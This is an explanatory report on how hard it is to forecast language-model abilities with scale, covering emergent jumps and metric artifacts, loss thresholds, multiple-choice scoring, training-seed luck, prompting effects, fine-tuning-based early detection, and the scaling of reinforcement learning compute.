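A model's score on one task can stay no better than guessing over several orders of magnitude of compute, then climb within the next tenfold increase. Averaging over many tasks hides these jumps because they happen at different scales. Some jumps appear only because the scoring gives no credit for partly correct answers, but others remain under finer measures. In one study of 46 tasks, only 18 improved smoothly as the loss fell. Chance differences between training runs and the wording of a prompt can also change whether a model seems to have an ability. The most direct method for predicting an ability before it appears has worked, at best, with a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. A run of 10^28 FLOP would use more than four times the compute of the largest known run.

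### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a chart of score against compute, scores stay at the level of random guessing up to some scale, then rise well above it. A forecaster who extended the flat part of the curve would predict no improvement.

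Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of abilities that appeared only above some threshold of training compute. OpenAI's GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2×10^22 FLOP, but did better than guessing on MMLU only at 3×10^23. The highest threshold was 2.5×10^24 FLOP, for Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model had failed that test, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed with the same general design and about eight times the compute. Scores that stay flat as compute grows are therefore poor evidence that more compute won't help.

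### How all-or-nothing scoring makes a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a task has L steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. If the score counts only fully correct answers, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

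The average number of wrong steps is L × (1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The table compares the two ways of scoring.

| Success per step | Wrong steps out of ten | All ten steps right | All hundred steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | practically never |
| 80% | 2 | 11% | practically never |
| 90% | 1 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |

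A moderate improvement at each step, from 80% to 95% success, raises the model's success on the ten-step task from 11% to 60%. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with 50% success per step has an 82% chance of getting every problem wrong on a test of 200 ten-step problems, which would make it look unable to do the task at all.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens had to change to make an answer correct, the jumps turned into steady improvement. When they kept the strict score but generated many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. Of the emergent abilities that others had reported on BIG-bench, over 92% appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics, both of which give full marks or none. They also produced artificial jumps in image classifiers by giving credit only when a model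 labelled every image in a set correctly.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation. On six BIG-bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even while the scores stayed near guessing. They still thought the explanation incomplete, since jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the answer has no steps that could earn partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, because a small shift in probability can change which option the model picks. They argue that the jumps reported so far may come from the analysis, but they don't rule out real ones.

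Forecasters could therefore predict the success rate per step and use it to calculate the success rate on the whole task. OpenAI did something similar when it forecast GPT-4's programming scores using the logarithm of the pass rate. But small errors in the per-step forecast compound. If the forecast is 95% per step and the true rate is between 93% and 97%, success on the ten-step task could be anywhere from 48% to 74%. Mistakes in a real task also aren't independent, since an early one can spoil every later step, while a model that detects its mistakes can recover.

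Even when a model improves smoothly at each step of a task, what people can do with it can still jump. Snell, Wallace and colleagues point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that the measure that matters for policy may be all-or-nothing. For example, a program that breaks into a computer system has to work from start to finish.

### Thresholds that remain under finer scoring

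Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied to the metric argument in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data. They compared the models' scores with pre-training loss instead of compute, which is an unreliable guide when training recipes differ. For instance, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute.

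On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to rise. These were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so the threshold depended on the loss rather than the number of parameters.

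Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which left the threshold in the same place. The second was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It began to improve before the threshold, as Schaeffer and colleagues would expect. But giving each of four options 25%, which requires no knowledge, scores (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, and the models did no better than that until they reached the threshold. The early improvement came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers, without any knowledge of the right ones.

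Du and colleagues didn't apply the continuous measures to GSM8K, so a strict score on a chain of reasoning could still explain the jump there. The MMLU threshold may also reflect the test's format more than knowledge. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that MMLU scores jump once a model learns how to answer multiple-choice questions, so the relevant knowledge could have built up gradually beforehand.

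Real thresholds exist in simpler settings. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric can't remove that limit. But it is unclear how many useful abilities resemble this task, and the largest models may already have enough layers for most of them.

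Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden jump in a score is weak evidence that the model itself improved suddenly. Du and colleagues found that at least some thresholds remain when the metric changes. Forecasters can't use either result to locate the threshold for an untested ability. Du and colleagues could identify the threshold of 2.2 nats only because some of their models had passed it, and the number applies only to their data and tokens. They also say there is no guarantee that larger models will reveal new thresholds.

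Even if the loss threshold for an ability were known, it would be hard to convert into compute near 10^28 FLOP, because the loss curve is so flat there. Lowering the loss by another 0.01 nats would take about 4 times as much compute on DeepMind's original Chinchilla fit, and about 13 times as much on Epoch's refit. An error of 0.01 nats in the threshold could move the forecast date of an ability by years.

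### From log-likelihood to a multiple-choice score

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem that affects even abilities without a threshold. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced it by following the calculation of a score one step at a time, for five families of models and twelve tests. For each question, the steps are:

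- Take the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write.
- Convert it to an ordinary probability.
- Divide by the total probability of the listed options, to get the correct answer's share.
- Mark the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

At each step, they measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute within a model family. On ARC Challenge, the school science test, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the start. The second step didn't change the correlations because it keeps the models in the same order. After the third step, only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75, and the fourth step lowered the correlations again. The other tests showed a similar pattern.

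The third step does the damage because it brings in the wrong answers. Here is a made-up example with four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probability of each other wrong answer | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct answer | −3.9 | −2.3 |
| Correct answer's share | 40% | 37% |
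| Result | right | wrong |

A larger model can be five times as likely as a smaller one to write the correct answer and still get the question wrong, because learning what a plausible answer looks like can also make a wrong option more likely. On several tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together with compute. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the incorrect ones varied by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore also has to predict the probabilities of each question's wrong options, and nobody has shown that this works.

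Switching to the Brier score hardly helps, because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. This weakens the earlier hope that continuous metrics would make abilities predictable, since a metric without sudden jumps can still correlate poorly with compute.

These shifts also don't cancel out across a test's questions. When probability moves between wrong options, the score changes only if one of them is nearly as probable as the correct answer. The test average can still follow a smooth curve if such cases change gradually with scale, but the loss alone doesn't determine that curve.

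These models had at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers scored them by comparing the probabilities of fixed options. Current models usually reason in writing before they answer, so the same calculation doesn't describe them exactly. But a similar problem can affect any score that depends on the correct answer beating a tempting wrong one.

### How many tasks improve smoothly?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models. They counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46, or 39%, did so. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

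- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction along the way.
- Noisy: the score tends to improve, but individual models are far from the trend.
- Trendless: the score shows no clear relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score is flat at first and then rises along an S-shaped curve.

The 39% comes from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, so it is not an estimate for frontier models. A task that showed no trend may have been too hard for all the models tested. Forecasters can also fit a sigmoid to a breakthrough task's scores once they start to rise. But a forecast for 10^28 FLOP has the same problem with tasks that are too hard for today's models, since scores on those tasks show no trend to extrapolate.

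Measuring the loss on different text can also reverse a conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture. They tested the models on CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage. With the loss measured on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner. With the loss measured on computer code, the C4 models did. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains code, so training on it lowers the loss on code without making a model better at conversation. On HellaSwag, the two sets of models followed the same curve with one choice of text and clearly different curves with the other.

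Details of the test matter as well. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second project that had used ten of the same tasks. Three of the ten showed clearly different trends:

| Task | In Gadre and colleagues' models | In the second project |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | nonmonotonic | smooth improvement |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | improvement | no trend |
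| MMLU | improvement | improvement, but with a different shape and amount of noise |

For CommonsenseQA, the two projects used different numbers of answer choices. For BoolQ, the models in the second project had losses too similar to reveal the trend. Lourie and colleagues left out another task, SocialIQA, because the test software had wrong answer keys. A forecaster who saw only one of the two projects could mistake any of these quirks for a property of the ability.

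Some tasks stay hard to predict even with a better method. The neural network that Hu and colleagues trained to forecast scores was off by 0.5 percentage points on HellaSwag but by 5.3 on BoolQ.

### What an average can't tell you

The usual reply is that averages remain predictable, and the forecasts by Gadre and colleagues support this. Averages are easier to predict partly because errors on different tasks tend to cancel out. If forecasts for 17 tasks are each typically off by 10 points, and the errors are independent, the forecast of the average is typically off by only 10/√17 ≈ 2.4 points. A jump of 50 points on one task moves the average by less than 3.

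The same arithmetic makes the average nearly useless for predicting any one ability. If a forecaster correctly predicts an average of 70% over 17 tasks, the model could still score zero on any one of them, as long as the other 16 average about 74%. The average is enough for a developer choosing between two training recipes, because it wants the model that is better overall. But a safety team that needs to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs a forecast of that specific ability, as does a company whose product depends on one kind of legal analysis.

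Ruan and colleagues found that models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so an average carries some information about individual abilities. It supports a rough guess about another standard test, but it is weaker evidence about a long practical task or a skill that depends on knowledge the developer has filtered out of the training data.

To forecast such an ability, the forecaster needs tests of the ability itself, preferably ones that give credit for each correct step. The forecast should also be a range wide enough to include a sudden jump in performance.

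### The luck of a single training run

Developers start each training run from random parameters and feed in the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. Most scaling studies train one model at each size, so their results don't separate the effect of size from that of the seed.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds at each size. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training data. At many sizes the results fell into two groups, with some models mostly succeeding and others mostly failing. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score of the successful ones. But the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success, and a chart based on one run per size can show the same switch.

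For example, suppose the chance that a model learns a skill rises steadily with size, from 20% to 50% to 80%, and a developer trains one model at each of the three sizes. Despite this steady rise, the developer has a 64% chance of seeing a clean jump from failure to success, which is equally likely to come at the second size or the third. There is also a 20% chance that a larger model lacks the skill when a smaller one had it.

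The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict score with a continuous one based on the loss of the worst token in each answer, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain these jumps. They also found a minimum size. Models with one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Runs first succeeded at three layers, but most still failed until the models were much deeper.

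Repeating this with large models would cost too much, so the team took the pre-trained Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomised its final attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each proportion of MMLU questions. With 5%, most models scored near zero because they never learned the answer format. With 10%, one group stayed near zero while the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or above. The version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored in that range with only 10%.

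This shows that luck can decide whether a small model picks up a format, but not that it would decide whether a frontier model can plan a cyberattack. Developers can also often repair a missing format in post-training. But a developer will probably carry out its first 10^28 FLOP run only once, so if an important skill does depend on the seed, a forecaster can give only a probability that the run will produce it.

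### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling, where larger models score lower, would be the worst case for a forecaster, because performance moves in the opposite direction to the one expected. It seems to be uncommon. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) cites a competition that found 11 such tasks and a BIG-bench analysis that found 12 out of 204. The trend can also reverse at a larger scale, as it did for GPT-4 on the betting task Hindsight Neglect.

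Some abilities are hard to predict because chance affects whether a training run learns them. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found ranges of model size in which the average score fell as models grew, because the larger models were less likely to succeed. The average score among successful runs kept rising.

Prompting may explain some cases in which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Hakim gave 1,485 problems from five standard tests to 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of the problems, or 7.7%, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion, by 28 percentage points on average. Hakim suspected that the large models were introducing errors by writing long answers. He retested seven models on those problems with instructions to keep answers short, for example under 50 words for mathematics.

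| | Ordinary prompt | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, accuracy | 84.4% | 81.3% |
| Large models, accuracy | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Small models' lead, all tests | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |
| Small models' lead, GSM8K | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |
| Small models' lead, MMLU science and mathematics | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| Small models' lead, BoolQ | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |

On GSM8K and the MMLU questions, the large models overtook the small ones, so they already had the ability. On BoolQ, the short answers didn't help, perhaps because the model has to combine several sentences from the passage.

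The size of the effect is doubtful. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so any change of prompt was likely to improve their scores somewhat. The retest covered only four large models, and two of them, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, fell below the study's own cutoff of 70 billion. The study is also a preprint by a single author.

If a change of prompt can raise accuracy by 26 points, a low score may only reflect a poor prompt. A trend built from such scores would understate what a 10^28 FLOP model could do with a better prompt. This is especially concerning for dangerous abilities, since a determined user may try many more prompts than a tester did.

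### Detecting an ability early by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities at which every existing model still scores at the level of guessing. They fine-tuned models, meaning they trained finished models further on examples of the task. They found that fine-tuned models start to beat guessing at a higher pre-training loss than models given only a few examples in the prompt. With more fine-tuning data, still weaker models can do so.

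They describe the score of a model with pre-training loss L as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is roughly the level of guessing, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The forecast then has three steps:

- Fine-tune several weak models on different amounts of data, often only a few hundred examples, and record their scores.
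- Fit both formulas to the results together.
- Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, and read off the loss at which an ordinary model should start to improve.

Snell and colleagues tested this on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. They used partly trained versions of an open model with 3 billion parameters instead of training a new model for each data point. The predicted thresholds were within 0.1 nats of the true ones on all four tests, and often closer. In some cases, the method worked using models trained with only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared.

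A fourfold lead in compute would give a useful but short warning, about 10 to 15 months if the largest runs grow by 3x to 5x a year. To detect an ability that appears at 10^28 FLOP, a developer would need a model trained with about 2.5×10^27 FLOP, more than twice the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The method would also have to become much more precise. On both Chinchilla fits, a model smaller than GPT-4 would reach a threshold 0.1 nats above the loss predicted at 10^28 FLOP, while no amount of compute would reach a threshold 0.1 nats below it, because that is under the floor.

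Fine-tuning can reveal a risk even without the formula. If a few hundred examples can teach today's model a dangerous skill, anyone with access to its parameters could do the same without waiting for the larger model. But the tester has to know which skill to look for and have correct examples of it. Producing those examples would itself be hazardous for some dangerous skills, and the method can't detect skills that nobody has thought to test.

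## Does total training compute still tell us how capable a model is?

Total training compute still distinguishes the capabilities of small and very large models, but it no longer ranks large models reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Developers can now shift much of the total from pre-training to reinforcement learning (RL). A finished model also scores higher when it reasons for longer, which uses inference compute that the total excludes. If a developer used half of a 10^28 FLOP training run for RL, that stage would use over 5,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the public studies of how RL scales.

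### One total, two stages

The scaling laws for loss assume that all training compute goes to pre-training, which used to be nearly true. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training until around September 2024. That month OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train such models with RL on problems whose answers a program can check.

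The share of compute spent on RL then grew quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek spent 100,000 chip-hours on RL for its R1-Zero model, or 3.75% of the pre-training compute. OpenAI used over ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. By July 2025, RL may have used as much compute as pre-training in xAI's Grok 4, judging by a launch chart that Toby Ord discusses in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025).

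A 10^28 FLOP training run could therefore use 9.9×10^27 FLOP for pre-training and 10^26 for RL, or 5×10^27 for each. The second split has 50 times as much RL compute, but the loss forecast is almost the same for both, since halving the pre-training compute raises the loss by only 0.004 to 0.006 nats under the two Chinchilla fits.

It also isn't always clear which compute to count in the total. A developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one.

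### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 used 3 times as much compute as GPT-4 judging by its benchmark scores, or about 14 times as much if OpenAI trained it on 100,000 H100s for three months. Epoch gives no figure for GPT-5, but thinks it very likely used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch also says that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than 3 times GPT-4's compute, or about 6×10^25 FLOP. If GPT-5 was one of them, it used at most a fifth of the higher estimate for GPT-4.5.

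Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing when it came out in February 2025. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. News outlets had run headlines announcing the end of scaling a few months earlier, and GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them.

Diminishing returns are part of the explanation, but the scaling laws predict them. Starting from GPT-4's scale, the Chinchilla fits predict that the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.03 to 0.04 nats, the next by 0.02 to 0.03 and the one after that by 0.01 to 0.02. A modest improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 is consistent with those numbers. Someone would need GPT-4.5's loss, rather than its reception, to show that pre-training had stopped following its scaling law.

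GPT-4.5 also competed with reasoning models. Epoch estimates that the new post-training methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute, though the saving is uncertain and depends on the benchmark. A model with ten times the pre-training compute but no reasoning would then only match a smaller reasoning model. Reasoning can't explain the comparison with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model. Anthropic may have had better data or post-training for code.

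Something may also have gone wrong in the GPT-4.5 run. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* points out that developers need time to learn how to carry out much larger runs, including how to handle the infrastructure and choose the data. OpenAI compared GPT-4's final loss with its forecast. The same comparison for GPT-4.5 would show whether the run fell short, but without it this explanation is speculation. Competition from reasoning models is the best-supported explanation, because OpenAI later beat GPT-4.5 with those methods.

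In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, it could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch gives several reasons why it probably didn't:

- A larger model needs more time and compute for every attempt at a problem, so each post-training experiment costs more.
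- The methods were new and needed many experiments.
- Good problems and test environments take time to design.
- Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and OpenAI couldn't afford a long delay.

A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though Epoch is unsure how much that mattered. GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 only in the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop once experiments are included.

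Developers couldn't avoid larger totals this way for long. Epoch cites an estimate that they were increasing RL compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, RL goes from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months, and any further increase noticeably raises the total. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly wrote that pre-training was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up". Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 Astra did if the newspaper figure of just under 10^27 FLOP is right.

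### Did pre-training pay off again in 2026?

Some outside analysts think total training compute still indicates how capable a model is. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic published a chart of its models' scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. Measurements from the chart put Mythos about 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. The previous 12-point gain, from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, took nine months.

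There is good evidence for the jump, but not for what caused it. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's size or training compute. Outside guesses at the compute range from 5×10^26 to 1.3×10^27 FLOP. They start from Anthropic's total supply of chips and assume what share went into one run. Guesses at parameter counts are even looser, ranging from 300 billion to 2 trillion for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on the training compute of closed models is limited after early 2025.

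Even a confirmed total wouldn't show what caused the jump, because better data, better methods and more RL could each have contributed. The same is true of Astra, since OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the compute between stages. Unusually large gains on tasks that a program can't easily check would be better evidence for the effect of pre-training, since RL helps least on those tasks. For now, it is plausible that larger pre-training runs are producing significant gains again, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each tenfold increase improves a model.

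### What public experiments show about RL

RL has its own scaling laws, though they are newer and less tested than those for pre-training. Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They describe the share of problems solved, R, as an S-shaped curve in RL compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

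- R₀ is the share solved before RL.
- A is the ceiling that the curve approaches.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

With B = 2, close to the value for the paper's best method, the model achieves 80% of its possible gain when compute reaches twice C_mid and 99% when it reaches ten times C_mid.

In the main test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the results up to 100,000. They also predicted a mixture-of-experts model's results at 45,000 GPU-hours from its first 16,000. Both runs stayed close to the predicted curves, and three repeated runs of the same method gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. These are good results, but the predictions reached only 2 to 2.8 times the GPU-hours used to fit the curves, and the test problems came from the same collection as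 the training problems.

The ceiling on RL performance depends on the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two developers with identical compute could therefore end up with models of clearly different ability. Some methods that look better in small runs have lower ceilings. RL also seems to achieve more when it starts from a stronger model, since the mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

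Each curve is also for a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. A developer couldn't usefully spend 5×10^27 FLOP on the 53,000 problems in that study. If the model has 5 trillion active parameters, and each token of an attempt takes 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to train on, that budget covers 125 trillion tokens, or 1.25 billion attempts of 100,000 tokens each. At 16 attempts per problem, the developer would need about 78 million problems to avoid repeats. That many good problems may be harder to obtain than the chips.

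More recently, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the shape of the curve is also uncertain. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps and fitted the results with both the S-curve and a log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. The two fits were almost indistinguishable over those 200 steps. When the team continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear law, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts for mathematics tests held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable.

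Developers' reports from 2026 support the straight line. Meta reported that its Muse Spark model's performance grew log-linearly on the training problems and improved smoothly on problems kept out of training. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed its RL for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps". But the line must flatten before performance reaches 100%. Meta also measured compute in training steps, which outsiders can't convert to FLOP.

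The longest extrapolation is in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), which trained agents in two video games and predicted performance with up to 100 times more compute. The predictions worked for an Elo rating, which ranks agents by how often each beats the others and which rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. The average game score did not extrapolate well. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless argue against expecting such laws in every RL environment. In one of the games, the best model size didn't always grow with compute.

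The table compares these experiments with an RL stage of 5×10^27 FLOP. The figures for R1-Zero and for Khatri and colleagues assume that the chips ran at a third of their peak 16-bit speed. Even at peak speed, Khatri and colleagues' largest run would have used only 9×10^23 FLOP.

| RL run | Estimated RL compute (FLOP) | 5×10^27 is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, games | 10^19 | 500 million times |
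| Cheng and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | under 10^22 | over 500,000 times |
| DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 10^23 | about 40,000 times |
| Khatri and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | 3×10^23 | about 17,000 times |
| Grok 4, if RL was half the total | 2.5×10^26 | 20 times |

Grok 4 is by far the closest, but xAI published no scaling law for it.

### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

Ord, who works at the University of Oxford, used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much ability RL compute buys. His argument has four steps:

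- On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%.
- The same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The slope is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The training curves for o1 and o3 together fit this, rising from 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude.
- Two earlier studies estimated that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute.
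- At half the slope, matching that gain through RL would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

A hundredfold increase in pre-training compute is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. On Ord's figures, RL can't provide another such step, because it is no longer a small share of training compute. When RL grew tenfold, from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute, total training compute rose by less than 10%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL makes the total 5.5 times larger.

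If a 10^28 FLOP model split its compute evenly between pre-training and RL, as Grok 4 did, both stages would be 20 times larger than Grok 4's. At these rates, the extra pre-training would be worth log 20 ÷ log 100 = 0.65 of a GPT generation, and the extra RL would be worth log 20 ÷ log 1,000,000 = 0.22. RL would supply a quarter of the gain while using half the compute.

At the same rates, if a share x of the budget goes to pre-training and the rest to RL, the gain varies as (log x)/2 + (log(1 − x))/6. This is highest at x = 3/4, so a quarter of the compute should go to RL. An even split would be only slightly worse, but giving RL just 1% would lose about as much ability as halving the pre-training compute.

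*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently found a similar share by experiment. It fitted a joint law for both stages and found that the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. The agreement with Ord's rates may be a coincidence, since his conversions are rough. If the share kept rising at the same pace, it would exceed 50% for a model with 5 trillion parameters, but Shen and colleagues decline to extrapolate beyond the range they measured.

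Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord read the slopes from only a few points on charts, and that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the cost. The slope also depends on the RL method. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the best method improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, the method DeepSeek had used. If RL's slope were twice Ord's estimate, RL compute would improve performance as much as inference compute does, and the best share for RL would rise to 40%.

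That comparison is enough to make the figure of 1,000,000 unreliable, but it used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's slope has doubled. Ord's point about cost is stronger because it holds for any slope. The rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 came while developers could multiply RL compute by ten at little extra cost, which a developer planning a 10^28 FLOP run can no longer do.

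### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

How much a large RL stage can add also depends on whether RL teaches a model anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models did better with many. The team also found that the original models could already produce the reasoning that the RL-trained ones used, and concluded that the original model limits what RL can achieve.

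A made-up test with two problems shows how both results can be true. Before RL, the model solves each problem in 2% of its attempts. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of its attempts and never solves the second.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 45% |
| 1,000 attempts | practically 100% | 50% |

RL has made the model far more useful for most purposes, but has reduced the number of problems it can solve when given many attempts. *Slowdown After 2028* notes that in Yue and colleagues' results, the original model overtook the trained one after between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test, and that more training tended to reduce the number of attempts needed. If this reflects a limit on what RL can add, the limit is severe, because models still fail many important tasks after 400 attempts.

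Cheng and colleagues found that the effect can be positive or negative. With up to 1,024 attempts, their most common result matched Yue and colleagues'. But on a planning task called BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved, RL raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the 48,000 mathematics problems used for training changed whether RL raised or lowered the score on a set of programming contests.

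They also sorted the models' solutions by strategy. The RL-trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the original model. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that the original model had not used in any of its 16 attempts at the same question. This doesn't prove that RL training produced new strategies, because a strategy the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts (0.95^16 = 0.44).

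A higher pass@k also doesn't prove that RL created an ability. If RL raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.05% to 0.5%, pass@1,000 rises from 39% to 99%, even though the model could already solve the problem before RL. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves just by changing how often it uses the strategies it already has.

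If RL mostly makes rare successes common, a developer could estimate a rough upper limit on what RL will bring out by giving the pre-trained model thousands of attempts at each task. This method would fail if larger RL runs teach new skills, as AlphaZero's training did in board games. Epoch AI says that RL has already made some tasks possible that the same model couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute, including many of the long software tasks used by the evaluation group METR. The public experiments suggesting that the pre-trained model limits what RL can achieve are too small to rule out RL teaching new skills at 5×10^27 FLOP.

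### Why a forecast needs an inference budget

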